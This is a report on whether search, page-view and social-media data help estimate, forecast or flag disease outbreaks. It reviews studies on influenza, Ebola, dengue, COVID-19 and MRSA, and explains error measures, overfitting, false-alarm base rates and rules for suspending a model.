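An autoregressive model fits a weight to each recent count, so it can capture a trend such as cases growing by 10% a week. Stronger baselines, which also allow for the season, reporting delays or the way a disease spreads, can be hard to beat. An influenza model by Osthus and colleagues that used no internet data outperformed every national entry, including many that did use internet data, in two of the CDC's forecasting contests.

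The second step is the easiest to get wrong, because health authorities revise their figures. The CDC has changed its first published influenza figures by up to 25% in either direction. In one American region, a revision of 0.03 percentage points moved the recorded peak of the 2014–15 season from late January to late December.

*Twitter Improves Influenza Forecasting* (Paul, Dredze and Broniatowski, 2014) shows how much this can matter. The table gives the average error of its estimates, in percentage points of clinic visits.

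| Data in the model | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases, as first published | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Past cases, as later revised | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| First published cases and Twitter | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| First published cases and Google Flu Trends | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

Adding Twitter data reduced the error in all three seasons. But if an analyst had given the baseline the revised figures, which nobody had at the time, Twitter would have appeared to make the 2011–12 estimates worse (an error of 0.14, against 0.10 for the baseline).

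Google Flu Trends helped in only one of the three seasons. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, got more favourable results from the same source. Adding it to past influenza levels reduced the error on new data by between 16.0% and 52.7%, depending on the length of the training period. An analyst who picks the training period after seeing the results can therefore make the searches look three times as useful.

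### Five outbreaks and three models

Aiken, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Real-time estimation of disease activity in emerging outbreaks using internet search information*, tested searches on five outbreaks: yellow fever in Angola (879 confirmed cases), Zika in Colombia (about 91,000 suspected cases), Ebola in the DRC (628), pneumonic plague in Madagascar (1,857) and cholera in Yemen (about 974,000). They compared three models:

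- Cases only: yₜ = α + βyₜ₋ₕ
- Searches only: yₜ = α + Σᵢγᵢxᵢₜ
- Both: yₜ = α + βyₜ₋ₕ + Σᵢγᵢxᵢₜ

Here yₜ is the number of cases in week t, h is the reporting delay in weeks, and xᵢₜ is the Google Trends figure for term i in that country. The two models that included search data used LASSO, which can drop unhelpful terms.

The team chose one to eight search terms per outbreak by common sense. Researchers usually look for terms that matched past cases, but Google's tool for this did not cover these countries. For Ebola and cholera, the models used only the disease's name. Each week, the team refitted every model to the outbreak so far and estimated that week's cases, assuming that official counts arrived one or two weeks late.

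The table shows the root-mean-square error, measured in cases. This is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count more than small ones.

| Outbreak | Delay | Cases only | Searches only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow fever, Angola | 1 week | 17.6 | 17.7 | 13.2 |
| | 2 weeks | 62.7 | 17.6 | 20.4 |
| Zika, Colombia | 1 week | 644 | 997 | 542 |
| | 2 weeks | 1,177 | 1,072 | 823 |
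| Ebola, DRC | 1 week | 15.3 | 17.0 | 15.2 |
| | 2 weeks | 28.1 | 18.1 | 27.4 |
| Plague, Madagascar | 1 week | 8.5 | 13.6 | 8.0 |
| | 2 weeks | 11.7 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Cholera, Yemen | 1 week | 4,225 | 18,532 | 3,973 |
| | 2 weeks | 9,157 | 19,487 | 8,497 |

The combined model had the lowest error in seven of the ten comparisons, but some of the improvements were too small to mean much. For Ebola with a one-week delay, its error was 0.006 cases lower than the baseline's.

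The largest gain was for yellow fever with a two-week delay, where searches cut the error from 62.7 to 17.6 cases. Estimates that used searches were no more accurate than with a one-week delay. The gain was larger because the baseline's error more than tripled, to about twice the average weekly count of 30 cases.

The baseline may have failed because its growth rate was estimated from only a few early weeks. If cases doubled every week in that period, the model would estimate that a count of 80 becomes 320 a fortnight later, even if cases had levelled off. Repeating the last count would avoid this error, but the study did not include that baseline. Part of the gain may therefore come from comparing searches with a poor model.

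Estimates based on cholera searches had a correlation of 0.65 with cases in Yemen, yet their one-week error was more than four times the baseline's. Correlation shows only whether estimates rise and fall with the cases. Doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged but could make the error very large. Yemen's weekly counts also changed gradually, which made them easy for the baseline to predict, and its correlation was 0.98.

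No model tracked Ebola well; correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.58. With a two-week delay, the model using searches alone had the smallest error, but that error was 18.1 cases, nearly as large as the average weekly count of about 20.

### The same outbreaks with the reports of the time

Aiken and colleagues then repeated the comparison using the situation reports that health authorities had published during each outbreak, with their gaps and later corrections. The models trained only on the counts that had stabilised by the time of each report. For the first week after a report's data ended, the average misses were:

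| Outbreak | Reports | Cases only | Searches only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow fever, Angola | 11 | 31.0 | 13.4 | 18.5 |
| Zika, Colombia | 7 | 1,089 | 1,215 | 584 |
| Ebola, DRC | 17 | 18.1 | 19.8 | 19.5 |
| Plague, Madagascar | 12 | 9.4 | 12.4 | 7.7 |
| Cholera, Yemen | 12 | 4,740 | 16,014 | 4,740 |

Search data still helped for yellow fever and Zika but no longer did for Ebola. For cholera, the combined model had exactly the same error as the model using past cases alone, presumably because LASSO gave the search term no weight. The gain for plague is uncertain because the prediction errors varied from report to report by about as much as their average size.

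The models could also correct the newest figures in a report, which are often incomplete. On 16 October 2017, the official count in Madagascar seemed to show plague declining sharply, but neither the final figures nor the estimate from searches showed such a decline. On average, though, Madagascar's reports were off by 5.2 cases for the latest week, while the combined model was off by 7.3. The model did better for Zika, with an error of 334 cases compared with 872 for the reports.

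Aiken and colleagues suggested that poor internet access, intense reactions to news, and unrest and violence might explain the weak results for Ebola and cholera. They examined only the role of news, by comparing plots of cases, searches and news articles by eye. In the DRC and Yemen, both searches and coverage spiked early, before cases rose. Because they did not include coverage in a regression, they could not estimate how much of the error came from news.

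Madagascar complicates the explanation because the combined model did fairly well there, even though searches for "peste", the French word for plague, also spiked out of line with cases. The team thought the first media coverage probably caused the spike. The model may have done well because it could also use past cases when the searches were misleading.

### A miss of 13 cases or of 431%

For yellow fever, estimates based on searches alone were off by an average of 13.4 cases in the test with published reports. The study also expresses this as a 431% error. Both figures are correct, but weeks with few cases can inflate an average percentage error. If a model misses by 13 cases in a week with 50 cases and again in a week with 2, the percentage errors are 26% and 650%. They average 338%, and nearly all of that comes from the week with 2 cases.

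Measuring error in percentages can also change which source looks more accurate. For the last week covered by each yellow fever report, the search-based estimates were off by 14.4 cases and the official report by 17.0. In percentages, the search-based estimates were off by 397% and the official report by only 81%. The percentage error can't exceed 100% when an estimate is too low, but it has no limit when an estimate is too high. Early official counts tend to be too low, so this measure favors them.

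Even a common disease can produce such figures in weeks with few cases. Xiao, Soares and colleagues (2025), in *Dengue nowcasting in Brazil by combining official surveillance data and Google Trends*, tested a baseline that repeats the previous week's reported cases. The baseline's typical error in the state of Amapá was 287 cases, or about 10,000%.

A percentage error is undefined when there are no cases. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* avoids this problem by starting at the first week with cases and stopping before the first week without cases at the end of the epidemic. That works for one continuous epidemic, but it would exclude most weeks for a disease with isolated cases.

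For small outbreaks, the clearest measure is usually the average absolute error in cases, reported alongside the baseline's. The root-mean-square error is more useful if one very large error would do more harm than several small ones, because it gives large errors more weight. For example, errors of 0, 0, 0 and 20 cases have an average of 5 but a root-mean-square of 10.

Neither measure is enough when most weeks have no cases. If a country has six cases in 156 weeks, a model that always estimates zero is off by an average of only 0.04 cases a week, but it detects none of them. The analyst should also count the weeks with cases that the model flagged and the false alarms it gave.

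A range is often more informative than a single number when cases are few. *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* (2025) evaluates ranges by coverage and the weighted interval score. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the range, which should be about 95% for a 95% range. The weighted interval score penalises both wide ranges and outcomes that fall outside them, so lower scores are better. For a single 95% range, the penalty is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. If eight cases occur, a range of 0 to 6 scores 6 + 40 × 2 = 86, while a range of 0 to 10 scores 10.

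### How small samples flatter a model

A model can fit past cases well even if its predictors are useless. If p useless predictors go into a regression with n independent observations, the expected r² is

p / (n − 1)

Subtracting the average from n figures leaves n − 1 independent ways for them to vary. A random predictor accounts for an average of 1/(n − 1) of this variation by chance, and ten such predictors account for ten times as much.

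Generous and colleagues used ten Wikipedia articles and 37 monthly figures for tuberculosis in Norway. Ten articles unrelated to the case counts would have an expected r² of 10/36, or 0.28, close to the 0.31 the study reported. If the months were independent, about one in 20 such sets of articles would reach 0.46. The expected r² falls to 0.06 with 158 weekly figures and to 0.01 with three years of daily figures.

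Adjusted r² corrects for the number of predictors:

adjusted r² = 1 − (1 − r²)(n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

The value is 0.04 for Norway and 0.38 for the study's monthly model of dengue in Thailand, which had an r² of 0.55, so the Thailand model does better than chance alone would explain.

This correction assumes that the team chose the ten articles without looking at the cases, but they picked the ten with the strongest correlations from up to a few dozen candidates. If views of 40 useless articles varied independently over 37 months, the best article would typically have a correlation of about 0.4 with the cases, or an r² of 0.16, compared with the 0.03 expected of an article chosen at random. Views of real articles tend to rise and fall together, so 40 articles provide fewer than 40 independent chances of a strong correlation, but choosing the strongest still biases r² upwards.

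Trying 57 time shifts gave each model more chances to fit by luck. For tuberculosis in Norway, r² rose from 0.31 with no shift to 0.48 at 20 days. For Ebola, r² was 0.14 at five days and 0.01 at seven. A real delay between reading and illness would vary between people, so the fit should not almost disappear when the shift changes by two days. More likely, a few days with cases happened to line up with a few busy days on Wikipedia. Neighbouring shifts use nearly the same data, especially when the official figures are monthly, so the 57 shifts amount to fewer than 57 independent attempts.

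Serial correlation, the tendency of one week to resemble the next, also makes chance matches more likely. Two unrelated series that each rise and fall slowly can easily move together for a year. A rough formula for the number of independent observations is

effective n = n(1 − ρ₁ρ₂) / (1 + ρ₁ρ₂)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between neighbouring weeks in the two series. If both are 0.8, then 158 weeks carry about as much information as 35 independent ones, and the expected r² from ten useless predictors rises from 0.06 to about 0.3. Velichko and Mahmoud cite work by Sato and colleagues in which stricter time-series methods eliminated a substantial share of the symptom searches that simple correlation had identified as predictive.

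Testing a model on new data reveals most of this overfitting. A regression with ten useless predictors, fitted to 37 months of data, would have a squared error on later months about 40% larger than a forecast that repeated the average of those 37 months. The analyst has to keep the later months out of every decision, including which terms and which time shift to use.

### The dispute over forecasting

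In 2014, Generous and colleagues concluded that most of their successful models had forecasting value up to 28 days ahead, the longest period they tested. Their influenza model for the United States had an r² of 0.66 at 28 days. Three years later, Priedhorsky and colleagues reported very little forecasting value in a follow-up covering six diseases and four countries. They varied the articles, the amount and age of the training data, and how far ahead they forecast.

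The earlier study had no baseline, so it did not show that page views predicted influenza better than past cases did. Suppose this week's influenza figure has a correlation of 0.8 with the figure four weeks later. A model that uses only this week's figure would then reach an r² of 0.64 at four weeks. Page views that reflected only current illness would also correlate with later illness, for the same reason. The 28-day result also came from fitting past data, not from forecasting unseen data.

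Other results of the follow-up were more favourable. Choosing articles by their relation to the disease improved the estimates, and accuracy depended relatively little on the amount or age of the training data. More data or more frequent refitting is therefore unlikely to fix the poor forecasts. Priedhorsky and colleagues argued that the poor forecasts were consistent with theory, as one would expect if people mostly search because of existing illness.

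Online data can still help a forecast by giving it a better starting point. Osthus and colleagues tested this with their strong influenza model, using official figures as they stood at the time. They compared forecasts made without online data, with Google searches used to estimate the one week the CDC had not yet published, and with the true figure for that week. The test covered five seasons, ten regions and the country as a whole. They measured forecast skill, roughly the average probability a model gave to the right answer or values close to it.

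| Information about the missing week | Forecast skill |
|---|---|
| None | 0.368 |
| Estimate from Google searches | 0.402 |
| True figure | 0.442 |

The improvement from searches was about as large as the gap between seventh and first place among the 30 models in the CDC's 2016–17 contest. It was a little under half the improvement a perfect estimate of that week would have given.

Adding search data made short-term forecasts worse in December and early January, when influenza usually rises fastest and hospitals most need a forecast. An average over the whole season does not show this, so an analyst should also compare errors for the weeks when people would act on the forecasts.

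### Tests from 2025 and 2026

One of the better recent results for search data comes from dengue in Brazil. The country had 9.48 million suspected cases in 2024 up to August, and health workers report fewer than half of dengue cases within the first week. Xiao and colleagues produced weekly estimates for 25 states and the Federal District from March 2024 to January 2025. They used one search term, "dengue", chosen using data up to the end of 2023.

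| Model | Areas where it had the lowest error |
|---|---|
| Searches only | 12 |
| InfoDengue, the existing national system | 10 |
| Past cases and searches | 3 |
| Past cases only | 1 |
| Previous week's reported count | 0 |

Adding search data to past case counts reduced the error in 19 of the 26 areas. This comparison somewhat favours search data, because the team left out the four most recent weeks of official data as too incomplete. The model using only past cases therefore had to project four weeks ahead, while the model with search data could use the current week's searches.

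InfoDengue is a stronger baseline because it uses the incomplete recent reports and corrects for their usual delays. The model using only searches had a lower error than InfoDengue in 15 of the 26 areas. In Rio de Janeiro, the authorities sped up their reporting during the epidemic. InfoDengue treated the faster reports as a sign of more cases and considerably overestimated the epidemic in March and April, while the search model's estimates stayed much closer to the final figures.

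Combining the two sources did not always help. In Goiás the combined model had a root-mean-square error of 342,330 cases, compared with 3,623 for searches alone, because it overfitted the data and produced absurd estimates in several weeks.

The results for COVID-19 are more mixed. Velichko and Mahmoud chose eight pairs in advance, each matching a search term with an official measure. They then forecast each measure 1 to 14 days ahead with and without the search data, using the same type of model and the same days. Adding search data reduced the average error for four pairs and increased it for the other four. Two of the four improvements were for vaccinations and the strictness of government restrictions, so search data helped with only two of the six measures of disease.

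Adding searches for "loss of smell" to forecasts of reported American cases gave the best result, reducing the error by 9.9% on average. The gain grew from about 1% one day ahead to 18% at 14 days, perhaps because recent cases are nearly enough to predict tomorrow's. Some searches can therefore help with forecasts two weeks ahead, at least when official counts lag behind symptoms. Searches for "flu", which the team had included as a stress test, gave the worst result, raising the error in forecasts of COVID-19 cases by about 15%. All the forecasts used case figures from an archive saved in August 2024, so the test does not show how well the models would have worked with the figures available at the time.

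Dengue and COVID-19 both provided hundreds of days or dozens of weeks with many cases. A small outbreak may end before a test can distinguish a real improvement from luck. Suppose the baseline misses by an average of 10 cases a week, adding search data reduces this by 1, and the weekly difference between the two models' errors has a standard deviation of 5. The average difference over n weeks has a standard error of 5/√n, so an improvement of one case would take 100 weeks to reach two standard errors. In a ten-week outbreak, search data would have to reduce the baseline's error by about a third to reach that threshold. Errors in neighbouring weeks tend to be similar, so the test would need even more weeks or a larger improvement. An analyst can pool several outbreaks to get more weeks, but only by assuming that people searched in much the same way in each.

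## Deciding whether to use the signal, and for what

Whether a weak online series is worth using depends on what it would be used for. The jump in Russian searches for plague in October 2026 would have been a false alarm in an early-warning system, but it accurately showed that many people were suddenly interested in plague.

### Three uses with different demands

Estimating case numbers is the most demanding use. Patients and the people around them have to produce much of the activity, and the number of traces per case has to stay fairly steady, because a change in either would change the estimate even if the number of cases stayed the same.

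An alert only has to prompt someone to investigate. The series must rise noticeably when an outbreak starts, but it doesn't have to show how large the outbreak is. The main drawback is the time investigators spend on false alarms.

Background interest is the right thing to measure when the goal is to gauge public concern. Velichko and Mahmoud describe a search as a trace of demand for information, which may come from people who are ill, worried, following the news or planning something. A ministry deciding what to explain to the public does not need to separate these groups. The Kenyan searches for "what is Ebola", for example, showed what people wanted to know. But search counts measure attention, not fear, and they leave out people who are offline.

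### Working back from an acceptable error

For estimates, Priedhorsky and colleagues propose setting limits before relying on any model:

1. Decide how much error the estimate can have, and how much deceptiveness (the share of it that comes from noise).
2. Work back to how accurate the input series must be.
3. Compare that with the series available.
4. Test the model in a simulation, where the analyst knows the true number of cases.

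Suppose a health ministry can accept an error of 20% in estimated cases. For the invented rare disease from the start of the report, with 200 cases, that is 40 cases. The analyst estimates cases by subtracting 1,000 background views and multiplying the rest by five, so an error of 40 cases equals 8 page views. Even if readers acted independently, a count of 1,040 views would typically vary by about 32, so the series is too noisy for the ministry to use.

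For the common disease, with 20,000 cases, the allowance is 800 views and the random variation is about 71 views. The series passes easily in a quiet week but fails in a week of heavy news, which adds 2,000 views. A drop from 20% to 16% in the share of patients who open the article would also use up the allowance, because that alone would make the estimate 20% too low.

A limit on deceptiveness guards against models that meet the error limit by coincidence, as a model built on basketball searches might. If the limit is 0.25, noise can be at most a third as large as case-driven activity. That allows about 1,333 views not driven by cases for the common disease and 13 for the rare one. A model can be less deceptive than its inputs if it gives suspect terms little weight, so the limit should apply to the final estimate.

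This is hard to carry out because nobody can measure deceptiveness in a real series, and official counts can be far from the true number of infections. According to *Ebola Outbreak May Be Three Times The Official Size* (Cullinan, 2026), the DRC outbreak may have been three times as large as the official figures showed in August. If so, a model that matched those figures perfectly would have underestimated the outbreak by about 67%. Antibody surveys can give a better estimate of past infections, but they require blood samples from the general population.

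A simulation avoids both problems because the analyst sets the true case counts, but the result depends on how realistic the simulated noise is. In their 2019 influenza study, Priedhorsky and colleagues built series that were on average one-third flu signal, one-sixth random noise and one-half systematic noise. For a rare disease, an analyst could take real view counts from quiet weeks, add the views from an invented outbreak, and then add a burst of news-driven views the size of a past one. The number of views per case would still be a guess, so the simulation should test a wide range of values.

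The proposal also gives no numerical limits, which have to be set for each decision. A hospital planning its staffing can tolerate an error that would be unacceptable to officials deciding whether an outbreak is over.

### Why most alerts for a rare event are false

Suppose outbreaks of a disease begin in 1 week of 500, and a detector catches 90% of them but gives a false alarm in 5% of other weeks. Over 5,000 weeks, it would catch 9 of 10 outbreaks and give about 250 false alarms in the other 4,990 weeks. Only 9 of about 259 alerts, or about 3.5%, would be real.

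*Automated real time constant-specificity surveillance for disease outbreaks* gives the general formula, here in simpler notation:

share of alerts that are real = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where s is the share of outbreaks detected, f is the share of other weeks with a false alarm, and p is the share of weeks in which an outbreak begins. The same detector performs very differently as p changes.

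| Outbreaks begin in | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 week in 500 | 3.5% |
| 1 week in 50 | 27% |
| 1 week in 5 | 82% |

Catching every outbreak would raise the share of alerts that are real to only 3.9%. For half the alerts to be real, the analyst would have to cut false alarms from 5% of weeks to about 0.18%.

A single detector of this kind gives fewer than three alerts a year, which a health ministry could check by phone. An agency running one on each of 200 series would get more than 500.

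Both f and p can change. The same paper found that the false-alarm rate varied in all five traditional detection methods it examined. For p, *Using Bayes' Rule to Define the Value of Evidence from Syndromic Surveillance*, which concerns animal disease, uses the probability of an outbreak in the particular week. If an Ebola epidemic in a neighbouring country raised Kenya's p to 1 in 20, 49% of the detector's alerts would be real. But heavy coverage of that epidemic might also cause false alarms in half of all weeks, in which case only 9% of alerts would be real.

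The choice of threshold can produce a high false-alarm rate by itself. *EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated warning platform for more than 50 diseases that uses official records instead of searches. When the platform has enough history, it rates a disease as critical if the latest count reaches the 90th percentile of past counts, or if its forecast exceeds the past maximum. In a stable series, about one week in ten meets the percentile condition. If outbreaks begin in 1 week of 500, at most 2% of those ratings can be right. For a disease with no cases in more than 90% of weeks, the 90th percentile is zero, so the rule as published would rate every week as critical.

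Accuracy varies so widely among systems in use that the average is a poor guide to any new one. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, a meta-analysis covering many kinds of warning system, reports that an average of 36% of alerts were real, with individual results from 6% to 95%. The share was 72% to 95% for systems based on text messages, but 6% to 7% for influenza and Ebola systems.

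Accepting more false alarms can lead to somewhat earlier detection. *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* compares doctors, who detected simulated outbreaks about four days after the release of spores, with a system that monitors symptoms before diagnosis. The system regularly detected outbreaks before the doctors did only when it gave about one false alarm every ten days, and then by an average of one day.

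### Adding a second source

Suppose a second detector has the same error rates and its false alarms are unrelated to the first one's. Both then give a false alarm in only 0.25% of quiet weeks (5% of 5%). When both give an alert, the chance of a real outbreak rises from 3.5% to 39%. However, only 81% of outbreaks trigger both alerts.

Searches and social media posts will seldom provide independent evidence, because the same television report can raise both. Suppose the second detector gives a false alarm in 60% of the weeks when the first one does. When both give an alert, the alert is then real only about 5% of the time. An analyst who treated the two as independent would think the evidence was nearly eight times as strong as it was.

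Laboratory tests or wastewater are better second sources, since news coverage does not change the amount of virus in sewage. A phone call to a local clinic may be better still. *Establishing an early warning event management system at Africa CDC* describes how staff at Africa's public health agency check each signal with official sources before classifying it as an event.

This checking takes a lot of work even when the signals are news articles. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* reports that staff reduced 99,945 items collected over five months in 2023 to 425 events that might threaten the country. Filters reduce the work. In a two-week German trial, described in *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, a broad filter let through 35,546 articles and caught 16 of 20 relevant signals, while a narrow one let through 1,138 and caught 15. A reader can discard most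 articles quickly because they name a disease and a place, details that a spike in searches doesn't provide.

### A test on Dutch hospital outbreaks

*Social media posts and online search behaviour as early-warning system for MRSA* (Van de Belt, van Stockum and colleagues, 2018) compared online alerts with a national register of outbreaks of MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium. Dutch hospitals must report an outbreak if it could restrict access to care, for example by closing a ward, or if it continues despite control measures. The register received 49 reports between January 2015 and March 2017.

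On social media, the team found 297 days on which at least ten public posts in Dutch mentioned MRSA. After reading the posts, they kept 37 of those days as alerts and discarded the other 260, most often because the posts contained only general information about MRSA.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak reported | 10 | 39 |
| No outbreak reported | 27 | 722 |

The alerts caught 20% of reported outbreaks, and 27% of the alerts were correct. The method classified 92% of the 798 cases in the table correctly, but a system that never gave an alert would have been right 94% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a method detects rare events.

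Google searches did little better than chance at identifying days with reported outbreaks. The team scored each day by how far searches were above their average for the previous three months. A day with a reported outbreak scored higher than a day without one 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The threshold with the best balance of errors caught 90% of outbreaks but gave false alarms on 72% of other days. Because the team chose and tested that threshold on the same data, it would probably do worse on new data.

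Some of the 27 unmatched social media alerts may have pointed to real outbreaks. Fifteen concerned nursing homes, which did not have to report outbreaks. If all 15 were correct, 25 of the 37 alerts (68%) would have been correct, but the team could not confirm them.

Posts and searches were correlated (0.42), so they were not independent sources. Both matched the register in only four outbreaks, generally one or two days before the official notification.

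Van de Belt and colleagues call the findings promising. That is reasonable for nursing homes, where inspectors can call an institution named in a post. For hospitals, alerts that miss four in five outbreaks add little to mandatory reporting. American searches for MRSA helped predict national hospital admissions, but an outbreak on one Dutch ward may involve only a few patients.

### A decision table

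The earlier checks can be put in order, so that an analyst usually reaches the cheap reasons to stop before the expensive ones.

| Check | Stop if | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Nobody would act differently on the result | All uses |
| Official figures | They show no clear rise or fall to fit or test against | Estimates |
| Expected traces | The largest plausible outbreak is below the detection limit | Estimates, alerts |
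| Calendar | The rise disappears once weekly and seasonal patterns are removed | All uses |
| Platform | The series is mostly zeros, or has a break that nobody can repair | All uses |
| News | Activity follows articles even when cases are flat | Estimates, alerts |
| Terms | Patients use none of the terms much more than curious readers do | Estimates, alerts |
| Baseline | Online data do not reduce the error on new data | Estimates |
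| False alarms | Investigators cannot check the expected number of alerts | Alerts |

A series that fails the news check may pass with different search terms. But if the expected number of traces is too low even with a generous guess at the traces per case, the series is not worth more work.

For US influenza, searches are worth using alongside official counts to estimate current cases, because they improved an already strong forecasting model by filling in the week that the CDC had not yet published.

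**US plague:** do not use page views for estimates or alerts. The official count never exceeded three cases in a week.

Searches and page views are not suitable for estimates or alerts about Ebola in the DRC, because internet access is poor where the patients are. A shortage of cases is no longer the reason, since the country had 12,550 confirmed cases by 2 December 2026, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

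### When official figures arrive months late

A weak signal is easier to justify when the alternative is no information. A baseline that relies on months-old counts will often be poor, so even noisy online data might improve on it.

The DRC Ebola outbreak shows why an earlier alert could be valuable. The government declared it on 15 May 2026, but genetic sequencing suggests that it may have begun as early as February, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak may have begun in February* (2026). An alert with a 3.5% chance of being right is worth checking if finding one outbreak early is worth more than about 29 investigations. This is more plausible if an investigation means a phone call than if it means flying in a team.

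But places with late official data often have weak online data too, and the delay leaves analysts little to train a model on. According to Xinhua, a WHO official said health workers may have mistaken some early infections in the DRC for malaria or typhoid. Families who believed those diagnoses had no reason to look up Ebola. The alert WHO received on 5 May described an unknown illness with high mortality, including four health workers who died within four days (WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026)). A laboratory confirmed the virus ten days after the alert.

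A weak signal is therefore most worth using where many people are online but reporting is slow. Even there, an analyst should say only that online activity is rising and needs checking. An estimate of case numbers would suggest far more precision than the data support.

### What to watch after adoption

A model can pass every check and still fail later, so the analyst should write down the rules for suspending it before putting it into use. If the baseline model runs alongside it, the analyst can switch to the baseline after a suspension.

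**A widening gap from official counts.** Repeated errors in one direction, like those of Google Flu Trends, are often more worrying than a single large miss. If errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, eight in a row in the same direction would happen by chance about once in 128. Errors in neighbouring weeks tend to be alike, so such runs are more common than that, but one is still a reason to investigate. A simple rule is to suspend the model when its average error over the last eight weeks is larger than the baseline's. Both checks depend on official figures, so the warning will be months late if the figures are.

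**A news surge.** Priedhorsky and colleagues point out that American searches for measles in early 2015 were ten times higher than at any other time in five years, although cases had peaked in 2014. The analyst should suspend estimates when news coverage exceeds anything in the training data, because the model's accuracy at that level is unknown. Alerts are also no longer needed then, since journalists are already reporting the outbreak.

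Some publicity returns every year. Searches for "flu" failed to track illness early in the American flu season, perhaps because of vaccination campaigns. Priedhorsky and colleagues removed that period and filled the gap with a straight line between the data points on either side. This works for past data, but a live system doesn't have the later point yet, so the analyst has to use the baseline until the period is over.

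It helps to track a few search terms unrelated to the disease. If they all jump on the same date, the platform has probably changed how it counts searches. McClymont and colleagues also describe slower changes that would not cause such a jump, such as new social media platforms and chatbots built into search engines. After a sudden break, the analyst should suspend the model without waiting for its errors to grow, because its weights no longer match what the platform counts.

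The analyst should resume using the model only after refitting it and confirming that it outperforms the baseline on weeks left out of the refitting. That may take a season or two for influenza, but a disease with a few cases a decade may never produce enough new cases to refit the model.
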